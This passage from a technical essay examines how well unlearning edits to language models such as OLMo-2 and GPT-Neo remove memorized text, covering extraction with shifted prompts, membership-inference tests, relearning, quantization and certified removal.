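| Model and edit | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 84% |
| GPT-Neo, sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 57% |
| GPT-Neo, neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 250% |
| OLMo-2, BalancedSubnet | 4.6 | 9.79 | 113% |
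| OLMo-2, K-FAC edit | 6.64 | 13.27 | 100% |
| OLMo-2, truncation | 6.33 | 12.78 | 102% |

Merullo and colleagues conclude that their edits and BalancedSubnet are more robust than the older methods, because the match length rose by only 5 to 7 tokens, compared with 16 for gradient ascent and 13 for sparse fine-tuning. Proportionally, though, it rose more for all three OLMo-2 edits than for those two methods. Merullo and colleagues also leave out neuron pruning, which ended at 14 tokens, about the same as the K-FAC edit, although pruning often made GPT-Neo repeat itself.

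After the K-FAC edit, the best shifted prompt recovered only about 13 of 48 tokens on average. That is still encouraging, but an average doesn't show how many passages the model reproduced in full. For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues found that altered prompts raised the share of passages reproduced in full from 22% to 56%. The paper on OLMo-2 gives no such figure. With BalancedSubnet, matches under shifted prompts averaged 9.79 tokens with a standard deviation of 14.36, so some must have been far longer than the average.

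Taking the best result from many prompts also lengthens the match for any text, memorized or not. Running the same prompts on comparable unseen passages would show how much of the increase comes from trying more prompts. The OLMo-2 test left out the reworded prompts, which had recovered nearly as much from GPT-Neo as the shifted ones had.

### Is the passage still too probable?

Membership inference, which Foster and colleagues used to test dampening, usually relies on how probable a model makes a text. For a removed passage, the useful comparison is with similar text that the model never saw. Cooper and colleagues turned this into a formal test. They score a passage and $N$ unseen control passages in the same way, then compute

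$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage, $\hat p$ is 0.005. A small value is evidence that the model memorized the passage, as long as the controls resemble it in source, length and style.

The probability test detects much more memorized text than checking whether the model recites it. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.74% of the 50-token continuations under greedy decoding. With the false-positive rate set at about 0.1%, the probability test identified 2.64% as memorized, after subtracting the expected false positives.

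For the books that Cooper and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 70B, the most probable 50-token stretch of comparable unseen prose had a probability between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. Suppose an edit reduced the probability of a memorized passage, given its prompt, from 0.5 to $10^{-10}$. The model would almost never recite the passage from that prompt. But if the edited model gave every comparable unseen stretch a probability of at most $10^{-21}$, the passage would still be at least 100 billion times as probable as any of them. None of the recitation scores for the K-FAC edit could detect this difference.

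Cooper and colleagues stress that a passage scoring no higher than the controls may still be in the weights, in a form that the chosen prompt doesn't bring out. A test with only an upper threshold would also miss passages that the edit has made abnormally improbable. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou therefore flag passages on which the edited model predicts more than 60% or less than 15% of the tokens correctly. They chose those limits by experiment for their own data, so other models would need different ones.

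The verdict can also depend on which tokens are scored. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes a case in which the decisive wrong token came after the 20 tokens that the measure covered. It also warns that a change in average loss could look like forgetting when the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Training the edited model further

A language model can stop producing something long before it loses the internal features used to produce it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language, then continued training on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules but could still interpret them in a prompt, and they lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages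 and then on only one showed the same pattern.

Although the result concerns grammar rules rather than memorized passages, it is a good reason to try to bring a suppressed passage back. The usual test is to train the edited model briefly and measure recitation again. Researchers can train it on the passage itself, related text or unrelated text, and each choice tests something different.

Studies disagree on whether training on unrelated text brings back removed content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on harmless text that doesn't overlap with the forgotten content tends to restore that content, largely because the two have similar syntax. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) used networks small enough that individual features can be read from the weights, and found that training on unrelated material moved the weights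 almost straight back along the path of the erasure. But in the small test model of *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), training on background text did not bring back a removed secret.

Training that same model on the secret itself restored it within one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, had detected the secret with perfect accuracy throughout. The paper treats these results as proof that the edit never removed the secret. The probe result supports that conclusion better than the step counts do, because even the unedited model took two steps by the same measure. The speed of relearning is also weak evidence without a comparison to a model that had never seen the secret, which might learn it within a few steps too.

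Curvature may help explain why later training reverses edits made by fine-tuning. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-70M on narrow data, then resumed training on text like its original training data. It split the resulting change in loss on the narrow data into the gradient term, $g^\top\delta$, and the curvature term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, of the Taylor expansion. The narrower the fine-tuning mix, the more the curvature term mattered. Ordinary training could therefore undo the new behaviour even when the training gradients didn't oppose that behaviour. By the same reasoning, an edit made by training only on a short forget set could be fragile, and mixing in ordinary text might make it last longer.

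The K-FAC edit involves no fine-tuning, so these results can't predict how it would behave. It deletes weight directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so training on ordinary text should do little to rebuild them. Training on a memorized passage would affect them directly. The edit also leaves 29 of the model's 32 layers untouched, and these may still hold much of what the model needs to recite the passage. A reasonable guess is that recitation would return slowly after training on ordinary text and quickly after training on the passage or similar text. Merullo and colleagues expect memorized text to resurface after further tuning, but they didn't measure this.

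### Rounding the weights

Developers often round a model's weights so that it needs less memory to run. This process, called quantization, can accidentally undo an edit. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values for each weight within a block, so many slightly different weights round to the same number. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning methods try to change the weights as little as possible, to protect the model's other abilities. If the changes are smaller than the rounding step, the edited and original models round to nearly the same weights, and the forgotten text returns.

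According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), an edit typically changes a weight in Llama 3.1 8B by around 0.000001, while the gap between adjacent 4-bit values is about 0.00084, so only about one weight in 840 would round to a different value because of the edit. The paper cites a 2025 result in which up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge came back at 4 bits. In the paper's own tests, every gradient-based method showed a smaller increase, of 0.06 to 0.07 on the paper's scale.

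Newer methods withstand quantization better. *KUDA* (2026), which changes a model's internal representations of the forgotten material, still worked after quantization to 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) flattens the forget loss around the edited weights so that rounding errors change it less, and also reports less recovery of the forgotten material.

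BalancedSubnet should easily survive the rounding done in quantization, because it sets weights to exactly zero and common 4-bit formats can represent zero. The K-FAC edit rewrites six matrices so heavily that its changes are probably also much larger than the rounding step. *Forgetting That Sticks* uses the same principle, setting a minimum size for every change so that the edit survives rounding. Surviving quantization shows that a change was large, which is weak evidence that it removed the information.

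Quantization can hide memorized text. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) planted strings in small models by fine-tuning, then quantized the models with GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to limit rounding errors. It could then extract none of 100 strings, although GPTQ had kept the fine-tuning changes almost intact. The rounding errors changed the output where the model was unsure of the next token but had almost no effect where it was nearly certain. An audit of only the 4-bit version would have missed text that the full-precision version still reproduced.

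### Comparing with a retrained model

All of these tests can compare the edited model with a reference model retrained without the passage. In the relearning test, the edited model should relearn the passage no faster than the reference learns it from scratch. TOFU and MUSE introduce the text to be forgotten during fine-tuning, so retraining the reference takes little compute because only that stage has to be repeated. For a passage that OLMo-2 learned in pretraining, a true reference would require a new pretraining run.

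One reference model may not be enough, because two models trained on the same data with different random seeds will give a passage somewhat different probabilities. Without several references, nobody can tell whether an edited model falls outside the normal range. Using comparable unseen text to estimate the passage's normal probability takes little compute, but it can't show how the rest of the model would have turned out without the passage.

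Some edits push scores well below the target. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method, MASC, on MUSE with 4-bit quantization. MASC's verbatim score on the Harry Potter novels was 0.87, while the retrained model scored 14.00. On news articles, quantization raised MASC's score from 1.10 to 5.79, so some text came back, but the retrained model scored 20.06. RULE also fell far below its reference on TOFU, scoring 4.1% against 62.2%.

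An unusually low probability for the removed text shows that someone has tampered with the model, though it may look like thorough forgetting. Suppose a person asks a company to delete a page about a lawsuit. If the edited model assigns the page's exact wording a far lower probability than it assigns to similar pages, anyone with the weights and a list of candidate pages can work out which one the company removed. Golatkar and colleagues called this the Streisand effect in their work on image classifiers, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph made it famous.

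How much a detectable trace matters depends on why the text was removed. A publisher who wants a novel out of a model may not care whether outsiders can tell it was removed. For a privacy request, the trace could reveal the fact that the person wanted to hide. BalancedSubnet is an extreme case because the edited model tends to answer memorized prompts with "measure", which reveals the edit even to someone who can't see the model's probabilities.

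### What would count as proof?

No number of failed attempts can prove that a passage is gone. If 1,000 samples from one prompt all fail to produce it, the true chance per sample could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if a million people each sampled once from that prompt, about 3,000 of them would get the passage. Computing the probability directly avoids this uncertainty, but only for the prompts tested, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ prompts of 50 tokens. Further training might also bring the passage back, and there are too many ways to train a model to test them all.

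Nor can the goal be a model that could never produce the passage, because under unrestricted sampling even a retrained model could. A guarantee therefore has to be about similarity to a retrained model, which is how Chuan Guo and colleagues defined certified removal in work published in 2020. Let $U$ be the edited model and $R$ a retrained one, both of which depend partly on chance. Removal is certified at level $\epsilon$ if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

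$$e^{-\epsilon}\,\Pr[R \in S] \;\le\; \Pr[U \in S] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[R \in S]$$

The set $S$ could be all models that output the passage for some prompt, or all that relearn it within ten steps. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the edited model is at most about 10.5% more likely than the retrained one to belong to any such set. This bound applies even to tests that nobody has invented yet, which no collection of experiments can cover.

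To get such a certificate, a developer must prove a limit on how far the edited weights can be from the retrained ones, and add enough random noise to hide the remaining difference. Guo and colleagues did this for linear models whose loss has a single lowest point, by correcting the weights with a Newton step and bounding the error it left. The loss of a large language model does not have this simple shape. In CurvDelta's experiments, a convenient approximation failed so badly that the measured drift was thousands of times its theoretical bound.

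The K-FAC edit doesn't meet these requirements. It starts from weights trained on the passage, adds no noise, and has no bound on the distance to a retrained model. BalancedSubnet and truncation also lack such a bound.

Other guarantees depend on decisions made before training. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, but Bărbulescu and Triantafillou point out that it takes a lot of computation for language models and makes them less useful. It also protects a passage less when the training data contain many copies. SISA splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each. If a passage occurs in only one of ten equal parts, the developer can retrain that model from scratch without the passage, using about a tenth of the original computation. This removes the passage exactly, but each model learns from less data, and a passage with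 copies in all ten parts would require retraining all ten models.
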